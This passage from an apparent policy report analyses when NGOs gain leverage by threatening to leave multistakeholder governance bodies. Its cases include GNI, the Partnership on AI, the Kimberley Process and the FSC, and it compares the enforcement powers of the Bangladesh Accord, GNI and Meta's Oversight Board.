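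Pooled funds spread this risk among several donors. The Internet Society's foundation has set up partnerships with Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, the UK and Craig Newmark Philanthropies that aim to direct more than $80 million to internet access and security by the end of 2029. These programmes do not pay for seats, but a fund for civil society delegates could work the same way. If five donors gave equal amounts and one withdrew, the groups would lose a fifth of the money. An independent committee could choose the recipients without telling donors how each delegate had voted.

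Pooled funding protects delegates less when the donors share an interest. Five AI companies in one fund would all have reason to object to the same rule, and five governments might all cut spending in the same recession. A fund with companies, governments and foundations would protect delegates better, provided no donor could choose who received the grants.

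## When does leaving, or threatening to leave, work?

A delegate with secure funding can still lose every important argument. The organisation behind the delegate then has to choose between continuing to argue and leaving, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Voice means trying to improve an organisation from within, by complaining or proposing changes. Exit means leaving it, whether or not the aim is to apply pressure. A threat to leave is a form of voice, but its force depends on the possibility of exit.

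Lowenstein (2025) recounts that Hirschman started from the poor service on Nigeria's railways. Few people pushed for reform, because the angriest freight customers had switched to private lorries. Easy exit therefore weakens voice, since the people with most to complain about leave first. But voice also needs the possibility of exit, because managers can ignore a customer who has nowhere else to go.

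Managers may prefer their critics to leave. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to create some exits for people "whose voice might be uncomfortable". Lowenstein gives the example of Cuba, which tolerated some emigration to reduce the risk of unrest.

### A model of the threat

Suppose an NGO asks the companies in a governance body for a stricter rule and may leave if they refuse. Let p be the chance that a refusal would make it leave, V what its name is worth to the companies, and C what the concession would cost them. If nothing else matters to the companies, they concede when

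p × V > C

Suppose, for illustration, that one group's name is worth 2 to the companies and the concession costs them 3. They refuse even if the group is certain to leave. If five groups whose names are worth 10 together are certain to leave, the companies concede, because refusing would lose them 10 to save 3. If the companies see only a 20% chance that the five will leave, their expected loss is 2 and they refuse. The threat works only if they think the chance is above 30%.

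For the threat to have force, the group must also prefer leaving to staying without the concession, and prefer staying with the concession to leaving. Suppose membership without the concession is worth 4 to the group and working outside is worth 3. The group will stay whatever the companies decide, and if the companies know this, they can ignore the threat. A sympathetic legislator or a strong court case might raise the value of working outside to 5, which would make the threat credible. But if membership with the concession would be worth only 4.5, the group will leave anyway and the companies gain nothing by giving way.

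The effect of one NGO's departure usually depends on how many others remain. A body with twenty NGOs may lose one without the public noticing, but when the last one leaves, the body can no longer claim to include civil society. Groups therefore gain by leaving together, but each has a reason to let the others go first, because those that stay keep their access and also benefit from any concession the others win by leaving.

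### Two departures from the Global Network Initiative

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) took part in the two years of negotiations that created the Global Network Initiative (GNI) and was a member from 2008. It resigned in October 2013, after leaks revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. EFF (2013) explained that companies could not discuss the secret orders they had received from the US government. It therefore felt unable to sign joint statements that relied on companies' accounts of their security, and it doubted that even independent audits would uncover secret interference.

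EFF said it would not feel comfortable taking part in GNI until the United States seriously reformed its surveillance programmes. GNI's seven company members at the time, including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, could not make those reforms. By EFF's own account, GNI had already made clear that the companies wanted permission to disclose more. EFF's departure is better understood as a way to protect its reputation than as a bargaining move. EFF credited GNI with making companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, supported the groups that stayed, and planned to keep advising GNI from outside.

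The business and human rights centre at New York University's Stern School asked for changes that GNI could have made. In their letter of February 2016, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) called for a shared vision, a credible and transparent way to evaluate companies, and more organisational capacity. They thought GNI should have dealt with these problems before agreeing terms for admitting telecommunications companies, and they found "insufficient appetite" for doing so among the board and members.

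GNI announced the same week that seven of these companies had joined as observers on the disputed terms. The centre offered to return if GNI took up its concerns, according to *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights explains decision to resign membership* (2016). No other member resigned with it, as far as the public record shows, and GNI has since passed 100 members. GNI later changed how it reviews its assessments, including by selecting reviewers at random from 2024, but nobody has shown that the resignation eight years earlier contributed to these changes.

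### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that publishes research and voluntary guidance on AI. According to its *Transparency and Governance* page, technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions created it, with multi-year grants from Amazon, Apple, Google, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), IBM, Meta and Microsoft. By 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups (VentureBeat, 2020). This majority had little to vote on, because companies were free to ignore the Partnership's recommendations.

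The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020, about a year after joining. It had hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms". In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar tools for mass surveillance. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Two of its members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known sellers of the technology.

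Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She pointed to Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a challenge to detect deepfakes. She also said the work had influenced how companies handle fairness and transparency, but declined to name the companies.

Access Now expected to do better outside the Partnership. It noted that more governments were becoming open to bans on facial recognition, and that Amazon and Microsoft had announced temporary halts to sales to police that June, during mass protests in the United States. But the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and EFF all led or supported bans while they were members of the Partnership.

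Access Now's resignation did not visibly weaken the Partnership on AI. Its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists more than 100 partners, including the ACLU and the free expression group Article 19, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Access Now, EFF, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch are not on the list. The last three were members in 2020, but the report does not explain their absence, so it is unclear whether they left in protest, let their membership lapse or followed Access Now's example.

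Companies now provide 53% of the Partnership's revenue and philanthropic donors 47%. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support, so companies cannot tie it to particular programmes, though they can stop giving. In 2026 a research director from the BBC replaced Apple's director of AI research as board chair, with vice-chairs from the bank Capital One and the AI Equity Lab. The Partnership announced six new partners in September and eight in October. A body that can recruit members this easily loses little when one group leaves.

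### The walkout over facial recognition

A joint departure should work better than a lone one, and privacy groups tried one in 2015. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, had brought companies and privacy advocates together in February 2014 to write a voluntary code on facial recognition. The advocates wanted companies to get people's permission before identifying them. EFF pointed out that Illinois, Texas and Europe already required this for commercial systems.

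After 16 months, the advocates asked whether a business should need permission to identify people by name as they walk down a public street, when those people have never heard of the business. The companies would not agree to require permission even in this extreme case, and all the privacy advocates who had taken part from the start then withdrew. The nine signatories of EFF's *Privacy advocates statement on NTIA facial recognition process* (2015) came from organisations including the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Consumer Watchdog.

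The talks continued without them. The trade association NetChoice told reporters that the groups' absence "won't stop us" from trying to write a code, in an article republished by Consumer Watchdog (2015). The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that NTIA was disappointed but promised further meetings. The remaining participants met in July 2015 and twice in 2016, and NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* records that a group of them agreed on best practices in June 2016.

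That text did not ask companies to get consent. Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) complained that it merely "encouraged" them to "consider" issues such as whether people had enrolled voluntarily. The federation had signed the walkout statement, so it had an interest in showing that it was right to leave, but its account of the missing consent rule fits the position companies had taken before the walkout.

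In the model's terms, p was 1 and every privacy group was leaving, so the companies must have preferred losing the groups' approval to asking people's permission. Permission could be very hard to get, since a system that identifies passers-by can hardly ask each of them first. The groups' approval also mattered little to the companies, because the code was voluntary and no law required the groups to agree to it. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation argued in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015) that companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain their business.

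### Global Witness, IMPACT and the diamond trade

Under the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, governments certify rough diamonds to keep those that finance rebel wars off the market. More than 75 countries take part, alongside the diamond industry and a coalition of NGOs. Global Witness, a London-based group that had exposed the trade in "blood diamonds" in 1998, helped create the scheme and held observer status.

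The NGOs tried smaller steps before any of them resigned. In June 2011 the coalition walked out of a meeting in Kinshasa to protest human rights abuses in the diamond trade (Global Witness 2011), and it boycotted another meeting there that autumn. Even so, the scheme authorised exports from two companies in Zimbabwe's Marange diamond fields, which the army had seized in 2008, killing around 200 miners. Global Witness left in December 2011, citing the decision on Zimbabwe and the scheme's failure to act on breaches in Venezuela and Côte d'Ivoire. One of its campaigners told the jewellery trade magazine JCK that the group had reached "the point of diminishing returns" and would push for standards on companies' supply chains instead.

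IMPACT, a Canadian non-profit that was also a founding member, stayed for another six years. It wanted governments to tighten their internal controls and to widen the definition of a conflict diamond, which covers stones that finance rebels but leaves out abuses by governments or private security firms. It left in December 2017, at the end of a year meant for reform. In its farewell speech, IMPACT (2017) said that its calls for change were "always welcomed, debated", but that real change never followed. IMPACT's *Non-profit announces departure from conflict diamonds certification scheme* (2017) also mentions increasing personal attacks on civil society members.

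Other groups stayed in the coalition. Nine organisations from Africa and Europe met in Antwerp two months later to discuss how it would work without IMPACT (Kimberley Process, 2018). The Belgian research group IPIS had similar complaints but kept calling for reform as a member.

Fourteen years after Global Witness left, governments were still arguing about the definition of conflict diamonds. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement following the 22nd Kimberley Process Plenary on conflict diamonds* (2025) reported the end of a three-year reform cycle that had included efforts to revise it. A single government can also keep a subject off the agenda. In its *Statement following the 21st Kimberley Process plenary on conflict diamonds* (2024), Global Affairs Canada complained that for the third year in a row Russia had blocked discussion of how its diamonds help pay for the invasion of Ukraine.

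The force of a threat to leave therefore depends on how much those who can grant the concession value the group's name. Jewellers had reason to want well-known NGOs in the scheme, because a diamond certificate reassures their customers. But governments decided what counted as a conflict diamond, and some of them profited from the mines in dispute. The NGOs' names might have brought those governments no benefit, or even harmed them. After IMPACT left, Arab News' *World diamond industry faces shakeup as NGO quits* (2017) suggested that Africa's producing countries might gain a greater voice. A member that expects to gain from a group's departure has an extra reason to refuse its demands.

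### Greenpeace International and certified timber

Greenpeace International, a founding member of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), announced in March 2018 that it would not renew its membership. It no longer had confidence that certification alone could protect forests, especially in countries with weak governance (Greenpeace International, 2018). It called on the FSC and similar schemes to publish maps of the areas that supply certified timber, along with assessment reports.

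A motion on digital maps of certified forests had failed at the FSC's assembly the year before because the economic chamber opposed it. Greenpeace International's demand had therefore already failed inside the organisation, though its announcement did not mention the vote.

FSC (2018) replied that the departure would not change its chamber system, because many other international environmental groups remained. The claim was largely right, since a chamber's share of the vote does not depend on how many members it has.

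The way Greenpeace International left also did the FSC little harm. Greenpeace USA (2018) and Greenpeace Canada (2018) remained members because they considered the scheme useful in North America. Greenpeace International still advised companies that needed new wood to buy fully FSC-certified timber and make extra checks. That advice may have been best for forests, since environmental groups had less say in most rival labels, but it meant that the FSC kept much of the benefit of its association with Greenpeace.

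### The .org sale, stopped from outside

EFF had more success, without threatening to leave, in a dispute over .org, the domain that many non-profits use for their websites. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, lifted the price cap on .org in 2019. Only six of more than 3,000 public comments supported this, according to TechRadar's *ICANN lifts price caps on .org domains*. EFF spent six months objecting to the new contract through ICANN's own procedures.

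In November 2019 the Internet Society, the non-profit that controls the .org registry, agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. ICANN's group for non-commercial domain users used its formal position to object. In a letter published by Internet Governance Project (2019), the group asked ICANN to negotiate binding protections for .org users and to refuse consent only if Ethos would not accept them. ICANN's chair replied in *Impact of the ORG Sale on Noncommercial Registrants* (Botterman, 2020) that ICANN would evaluate the sale thoroughly and apply "a standard of reasonableness", but he did not respond to any of the group's specific requests.

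Campaigners outside ICANN asked it to stop the sale of the .org registry. By EFF's count, 871 organisations and 27,183 people signed their open letter. Protesters gathered outside ICANN's offices in Los Angeles, and six members of Congress urged it to examine the deal more closely. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, began questioning ICANN in January 2020. On 15 April he urged it to reject the sale and promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profits. The board refused its consent on 30 April.

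ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) describe Becerra's letter as only one factor in the decision. The board also objected to the $360 million of debt the registry would take on, its conversion into a for-profit company and Ethos's lack of experience in running a registry. To reassure non-profits, Ethos had offered a "Stewardship Council" with a veto over changes to policies on censorship and user data. The board feared that the owners could capture this council, because the registry's own directors would have to approve its members.

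Still, Becerra was the only opponent who could act against ICANN if it departed from its charitable purposes, because ICANN is a California non-profit and his office supervises such organisations. Domain Name Wire's *ICANN's attorney general problem* (2020) observed that he had "teeth" and that his action might extend beyond this one deal. His first letter also helped delay the decision by several months, which gave the opposition time to grow. EFF thinks the campaign's noise drew his attention, and that seems likely, though he might have intervened anyway.

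This worked because ICANN had to consider a possible lawsuit and could withhold consent on reasonable grounds under its contract with the registry, whether or not it cared about the campaigners' approval. The campaigners also had the easier task of keeping an existing arrangement, and they did less well when they wanted something new. Access Now's *To #SaveDotOrg, we still need safeguards* shows that in June 2020 they were asking the registry's owners for affordable prices, stronger protection for free expression and better governance.

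Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, used its right to a hearing to challenge ICANN's removal of the price cap before an independent review panel. This got further than more than 3,000 comments had. CircleID's *Removal of Price Caps for .ORG and .INFO Found Improper by IRP* (2023) reported that the panel found the removal improper.

### What a group gives up by leaving

GNI members hear about companies' problems in confidence, and a group that leaves loses this access. Both EFF and Access Now acknowledged in their letters that they had learned from other members. EFF hoped to make up for some of the loss by working with companies directly, which is easier for a large, well-known organisation than for a small one with few industry contacts.

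A departing group also gives up its votes. If a strict group leaves GNI's board and a milder one takes its seat, the NGOs formally keep their veto over major decisions but will use it less often. This is Hirschman's railway problem again, since the members most willing to object leave first.

When nobody replaces the dissenters, the companies can finish alone, as they did on facial recognition. The diamond industry made a similar argument against Global Witness's withdrawal from the blood diamonds scheme. *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (Mines and Communities, 2011) quotes Eli Izhakoff, president of the World Diamond Council, as saying that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged". But Izhakoff had an obvious interest in keeping Global Witness inside, and it had already taken part for more than eight years without getting the reforms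 it wanted.

Leaving saves money and staff time. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that he had thought exit generally required no sacrifice unless members were loyal, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. If a group has two policy staff, a seat that occupies one of them takes up half its capacity. EFF gave this reason for leaving the facial recognition talks, and Access Now wanted to focus on more effective work.

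A group can also leave gradually. It can miss a meeting, withdraw from one working group, refuse to sign a statement or become an observer, and return if the companies respond. The group gives up less this way than by resigning, but it also puts less pressure on the companies. The Kimberley coalition's walkout and boycott did not stop the exports from Marange. EFF resigned only after W3C had published its encrypted video standard, when leaving could no longer change the text.

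### Companies can leave too

The same model applies when a company might leave. Suppose a strict rule is worth 5 to the NGOs and a large company's membership is worth 8 to them, because the rule protects only people whose data or workplace the body covers. If the rule would bring a 70% chance of the company leaving, the NGOs' expected loss is 5.6, which is more than the rule is worth, so they do better to drop it. These numbers are also invented, but NGOs face this pressure wherever membership is voluntary. A company that leaves GNI also stops paying dues.

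*Which Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?* analysed 15,853 companies that joined the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for responsible business, between 2000 and 2015. It found that small and medium-sized companies were more likely to leave than larger and publicly traded ones. Early members were less likely to leave than later ones, as were companies in countries where the Compact had a local network.

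A large listed company may stay because investors and journalists would notice its departure, which would give NGOs some hold over it. But the Compact asks much less of its members than an initiative that can order them to compensate workers, and the same company might well leave a body that imposed such costs. Companies have no need to stay in a body whose rules cannot work without them, as the advertising industry showed when it withdrew from W3C's Do Not Track talks.

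### Seven departures and one outside campaign

| Case | Demand | Did others leave? | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF leaves GNI, 2013 | Reform of US surveillance, which GNI could not grant | No joint departure | GNI continued and later grew |
| Nine privacy advocates leave US talks on facial recognition, 2015 | Consent before identification | All advocates who had taken part throughout left together | Remaining participants agreed on best practices without a consent rule |
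| NYU centre leaves GNI, 2016 | Shared vision, credible evaluation, more capacity | No joint departure | Telecommunications companies joined on the terms it opposed |
| Global Witness leaves the Kimberley Process, 2011 | Action on Zimbabwe and other failures | The coalition had walked out and boycotted, but mostly stayed | The scheme continued, and IMPACT left six years later |
| IMPACT leaves the Kimberley Process, 2017 | Wider definition, stronger controls | At least nine groups stayed | Governments were still trying to revise the definition in 2025 |
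| Greenpeace International leaves the FSC, 2018 | Public maps and assessment reports | US and Canadian offices stayed | The FSC kept its chamber system |
| Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI, 2020 | Ban on facial recognition, more influence on companies | Three other groups are no longer listed, for unknown reasons | The Partnership kept recruiting members |
| Campaign against the .org sale, 2019–2020 | Stop the sale | Nobody threatened to leave | ICANN refused consent after the attorney general intervened |

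None of the seven departures is known to have led to the demand being met. This is evidence against the view that leaving usually works, since seven failures would occur less than 1% of the time if each departure had an independent 50% chance of success. It is much weaker evidence that leaving never works, since with a 25% chance of success, seven failures would occur about 13% of the time. The cases are also not fully independent, because two concern GNI and two the Kimberley Process. If they are counted as five bodies, five failures would occur about 24% of the time at the same 25% chance of success.

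The sample probably understates how well threats work, because a group that wins its demand has no reason to resign. For example, 100 groups might threaten to leave. Forty win their demand and stay, and three of the 60 that leave win theirs later. A researcher who read only the resignation letters would find a success rate of 5%, although 43 of the 100 groups had won their demand. The sample would also miss small groups that stop attending without a public statement.

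Successful threats are hard to find because companies seldom explain why they changed a draft, and the Partnership on AI rarely discloses which members contributed to its policy papers. Arnstein described one of the few documented examples, in which Philadelphia residents won their terms without carrying out their threat.

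## What makes a body's decisions binding on companies?

A group that stays in a governance body can win a vote that companies then ignore. Of the 45 initiatives MSI Integrity counted, ten had no power to sanction members. A body that has sanctions can use them only if its members can find out what companies are doing. The Bangladesh Accord on factory safety, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) and Meta's Oversight Board differ widely on both points.

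### Why brands signed the Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,130 people. Labour groups had been asking clothing brands for a binding safety agreement since 2011. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, a network involved in those talks, Gap helped write the text but announced in October 2012 that it would not join, because it preferred to control its own factory monitoring with no role for workers or unions. The clothing group PVH and the German retailer Tchibo signed, but the programme needed more companies before it could start.

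The collapse put new pressure on the brands, as reporters and activists found well-known labels in the rubble and the brands faced public anger in their home markets. The new agreement is dated 13 May, nineteen days after the collapse. Gap, Walmart and other North American companies still refused to sign and set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in which unions did not share control.

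### What the contract required

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Its steering committee had up to three company seats, three union seats and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. The committee sought a consensus and decided by majority vote when it could not reach one.

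The contract does not specify whether the chair could vote. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo written with two other labour groups that had witnessed the contract, puts the unions' share at half of the voting seats, which implies that the chair could not vote. In that case, the unions could block any decision but needed at least one company vote to pass one.

That weakness mattered less than it does at GNI, where the board cannot find against a company without company votes. Under the Accord, unions did not have to win a vote to learn about safety problems at a factory. The Accord's steering committee appointed an independent safety inspector but could not interfere with inspections or reports unless there was clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. The inspector had two weeks to send each report to the factory's managers and safety committee, any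 union there, the brands and the steering committee. The public received the report and the repair plan within six weeks.

Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs on a fixed schedule and, as a last resort, stop buying from a factory that refused. They also had to agree prices that made the repairs affordable, or help in another way, such as by offering loans. Each brand paid towards the programme's costs in proportion to its production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

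A union that thought a brand was breaking these terms could take the dispute to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, a private hearing whose result both had agreed in advance to accept. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award, so the three company votes on the committee could not protect a brand. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to have a similar right to sue under tripartism, though the Accord's right came from a contract instead of a statute.

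### Two arbitration cases

IndustriALL and UNI used this right twice, bringing a case against one brand in July 2016 and another in October. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers fix hazards on time or ensured that the suppliers could afford to. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) records that in September 2017 the tribunal agreed to hear both cases but kept the brands' names confidential. One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, before a hearing planned for March.

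IndustriALL reported that the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, plus $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) puts the two brands' total payments for repairs at more than $2.3 million.

The $2 million came to less than $13,400 per factory. Each case took more than a year to settle, and the unions depended on a law firm that worked for free. The brands avoided public embarrassment because the cases were confidential, and because both cases settled, the tribunal never ruled on how much a brand must do for its suppliers. Still, both brands paid, even though companies held half the votes on the committee that first considered the disputes.

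### Did the factories become safer?

Inspectors found more than 140,000 safety violations, and factories have since fixed most of them, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories*. The consortium, an American labour monitoring group, was a witness to the Accord and has an interest in its success.

An independent survey of 1,500 garment workers in 2017 also found improvements (Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman 2020, *Workers' Views on Multi-stakeholder Initiatives in Bangladesh*). In factories affiliated to the Accord, alone or together with the Alliance, 91.5% of workers said building safety had improved since Rana Plaza, compared with 53.2% in other factories. Affiliated factories were usually larger, and large factories tend to have better conditions anyway. After adjusting for size and several other differences, the gap among medium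 and large factories was about 22 percentage points.

Gains were smaller or absent on subjects that the Accord did not cover. In each group of factories, about 57% of workers said that supervisors behaved better. The safety programmes may therefore explain the larger gains on subjects the Accord did cover, since a general difference between good and bad employers would probably have affected supervisors' behaviour too.

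The survey cannot separate the Accord from the Alliance, because more than half of the workers were in factories that belonged to both. Ahsan and Iqbal (2025), in *Does social compliance lead to export upgrading?*, attribute the success of the safety upgrades largely to the buyers' threat to end orders, which both schemes used. An experiment with Alliance buyers supports this. In Boudreau's *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, buyers enforced a legal requirement for worker-manager safety committees in 41 of 84 factories, chosen at random. Those 41 factories complied better with the law and improved on measures of physical safety and safety awareness.

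Motivated buyers can make factories safer without giving unions half the votes. Union seats and the right to arbitration matter more once buyers lose interest, because unions can then take action against them. The arbitration cases are evidence of this, but no study has measured how much safer the cases made the factories.

Factories had to pay for most of the repairs. In Ahsan and Iqbal's preliminary results, compliance is associated with less improvement in product quality but more use of cost-saving and monitoring technology. The most pessimistic estimate comes from *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, which compares Bangladesh with a statistical model of the country without the disaster and the response to it. Bangladesh had 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017 than the model predicted.

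That estimate reflects more than the Accord's effects, because the government also raised the minimum wage and buyers became more reluctant to use small subcontractors. Bossavie and colleagues (2019), whose method VoxEU describes, compared garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi industries. They found that working conditions improved, but that women's wages rose at first and then fell. Workers who lost their jobs had no vote on whether the extra safety was worth the lost jobs, though the unions on the committee might have claimed to speak for them.

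### Factory owners gain seats

The Accord bound the brands and unions that signed it, but not the Bangladeshi government or the factory owners. A second agreement in 2018 gave the unions a veto, on paper, over an early handover to a national regulator, because unions, brands, the owners' association, the International Labour Organization and the government all had to agree that strict conditions had been met.

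Factory owners who had lost customers went to court, and the government threatened to shut the programme down. In May 2019 the steering committee agreed to hand its work in Bangladesh to a new body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council (RSC), which took over in June 2020. The trade publication Just Style reported that the council's board has eighteen members, six each from the factory owners, the brands and the unions. The unions' share fell from half to a third, so they could no longer block a majority decision that owners and brands both supported.

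In their 2025 memo, the labour groups blame the new structure for weaker enforcement. The council excluded 24 factories from doing business with Accord brands in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in the first ten months of 2024. This decline is ambiguous, because a successful programme would also exclude fewer factories as more of them became safe.

Changes to the rules are better evidence. The council created an extra grace period that it could grant to a factory for "willingness/cooperativeness", or for correcting 90% of the problems found in its first inspection, even if the remaining 10% included a missing fire alarm. The minutes of a March 2023 board meeting record that it was now "much easier" for factories to return to good standing.

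The 2019 deal also weakened the penalty that came with exclusion. Previously, when a factory was excluded, brands had to stop buying from all of its owner's factories. The owners' associations promised instead to withdraw, within four weeks, the customs permit that an excluded factory needed to import materials duty-free. The labour groups calculated that this took more than thirteen months on average. Of 57 excluded factories, at least 44 were still exporting more than 60 days after exclusion, and at least 13 of these were shipping to Accord brands. The council was supposed to respond to missed deadlines by excluding all of the owner's factories, but it never did.

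Boiler inspections suffered as well. According to its April 2024 minutes, the council decided to hire 27 more engineers after repeated requests from its union directors and the labour groups. By December 2024, four years after launching its programme, the council had not completed inspections at 1,211 of 1,476 factories. A boiler at one of the factories in the programme exploded the next month and injured at least 30 people. Brands had already delayed inspections under the old board to avoid antagonising the owners, so the new board is not solely to blame.

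University of Essex's *After the Accord* (2025) notes criticism that the council discloses fewer inspection reports and less compliance data than the Accord did.

Even winning a vote on the new board may not be enough to bind companies. In October 2025 the board decided to let workers complain about wages, contracts and union rights as well as safety. Brands and unions supported this, but the owners' representatives opposed it. The owners' association then told its members not to respond to such complaints, according to The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025). By February 2026 the expansion was on hold until the council could start with selected factories.

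### The Accord in 2026

When the second agreement was about to expire in 2021, the brands had not signed a successor. Just Style's *Bangladesh Accord unions to withdraw from RMG council* reported that IndustriALL and UNI had given notice that they would leave the council. Brands and unions extended the agreement by three months, then signed a new binding one, the International Accord, which took effect that September. Other pressures were also at work, so the threat may not have been decisive, but this is a rare documented case of a group getting the result it wanted after threatening to leave.

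The International Accord announced in September 2026 that 300 brands had signed, more than any earlier version. They buy from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan that employ over 3.4 million workers. The framework agreement renews automatically for three more years, and Pakistan's programme is due to run until the end of 2029.

Bangladesh's programme is less secure because its separate agreement expires on 31 December 2026. According to an April notice published alongside the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026), brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a renewal, and hundreds of factories had not fixed all their hazards. By early December, there was no public sign of a renewal.

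### GNI's confidential assessments

GNI has no inspector of its own. A company reports on itself after its first year and later hires an assessor to review its procedures and a selection of specific cases. GNI's board uses the results to decide whether the company complies with GNI's principles.

The directors therefore see an outsider's findings, but the assessor can work only with what the company provides. Companies may withhold legally privileged material and trade secrets, and secrecy laws can prevent them from sharing the government orders that matter most.

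The Global Network Initiative (GNI) charter forbids members to disclose anything a participant has marked as confidential, or even to reveal that a confidential discussion took place. GNI can expel a member that breaks this rule. If an NGO director learns in confidence that a company gave police a journalist's messages without a valid order, the director can raise this with the board, but the NGO cannot use it in a campaign.

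GNI may publish whether a company is in good standing and a summary of what it has done to promote the principles. Under its charter, GNI is to forward user complaints about a company to that company until GNI develops its own procedure.

GNI is not known to have found any company non-compliant, and its board cleared every company it assessed in the three rounds of results published between 2014 and 2020, including eleven in the last round. The test was whether a company was making good-faith efforts to apply the principles and improving over time, so a company could pass despite serious mistakes. This record might reflect careful members, a lenient test or the fact that failing a company requires company votes, and the published summaries are too general to show which.

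### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. The board began taking cases in October 2020. Its members include academics, lawyers, journalists and former politicians, who serve as individuals and do not represent constituencies. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it select the other members.

Meta must carry out its Oversight Board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so could break the law. If the board recommends a policy change, Meta must reply publicly but may refuse.

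In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ruled on a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Its order to remove the video was binding, but its recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months was not. Meta removed the video but left the accounts active.

Meta's Oversight Board reports that by late 2025 it had made more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta had adopted or made progress on about three-quarters of them. This is a fairly high rate for advice, but it includes unfinished work and counts minor clarifications the same as major reforms. It also leaves out decisions on which Meta did not consult the board. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, and it loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised the changes that April as hasty but could not reverse them.

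The board also depends on Meta for information. When the board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, it asked Meta 46 questions. Meta declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. Later that year the board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment. Unlike GNI's directors, the board's members could publish such complaints.

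Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Trustees handle the money, so Meta cannot stop a member's pay over an unwelcome ruling. But the board will eventually need more money, and Meta decides whether to provide it. In January 2026 the board took up its first case about a permanent account ban. This extended its reviews beyond individual posts but did not give it control over Meta's policies.

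### Enforcement and information compared

| Body | What can happen if a company refuses to comply | What members see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord, 2013 | Unions can go to arbitration and then to court | Inspection reports on individual factories | The same reports, within six weeks |
| Oversight Board | Meta would break a public promise if it ignored a ruling, but it may refuse recommendations | What Meta provides, mostly about single cases | Full rulings, including Meta's refusals to answer questions |
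| GNI | The board can review or expel the company, but only with company votes | An assessor's findings on procedures and selected cases | Good standing and general summaries |

The table ranks the bodies by how enforceable their decisions are, from most to least. The Oversight Board ranks above GNI because no Meta employee votes on its rulings, though its power is narrow and depends on a promise. GNI's directors probably have better information than the Oversight Board's members, since an outsider has examined the company's procedures for them. But they can do less with it, because they must keep it secret and need company votes to act.

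### Do companies need a disaster or the threat of a law?

The Bangladesh Accord's history suggests that a disaster can push companies to accept binding terms. Only two brands had signed the earlier agreement when the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed, and the Accord replaced it within three weeks. Political pressure led to the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008, after Congress criticised Yahoo for giving Chinese authorities information about a dissident and some members wanted a law to restrict such cooperation. But GNI's obligations were much weaker than the Accord's. A threatened law may persuade companies to join a body without persuading them to accept terms that others can enforce.

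A disaster does not always lead companies to accept a binding agreement. Gap and Walmart refused to sign the Accord after the same disaster that led other brands to sign it. In Pakistan, more than 250 workers died in the Ali Enterprises factory fire in 2012, but brands and unions did not start a binding programme there until 2023.

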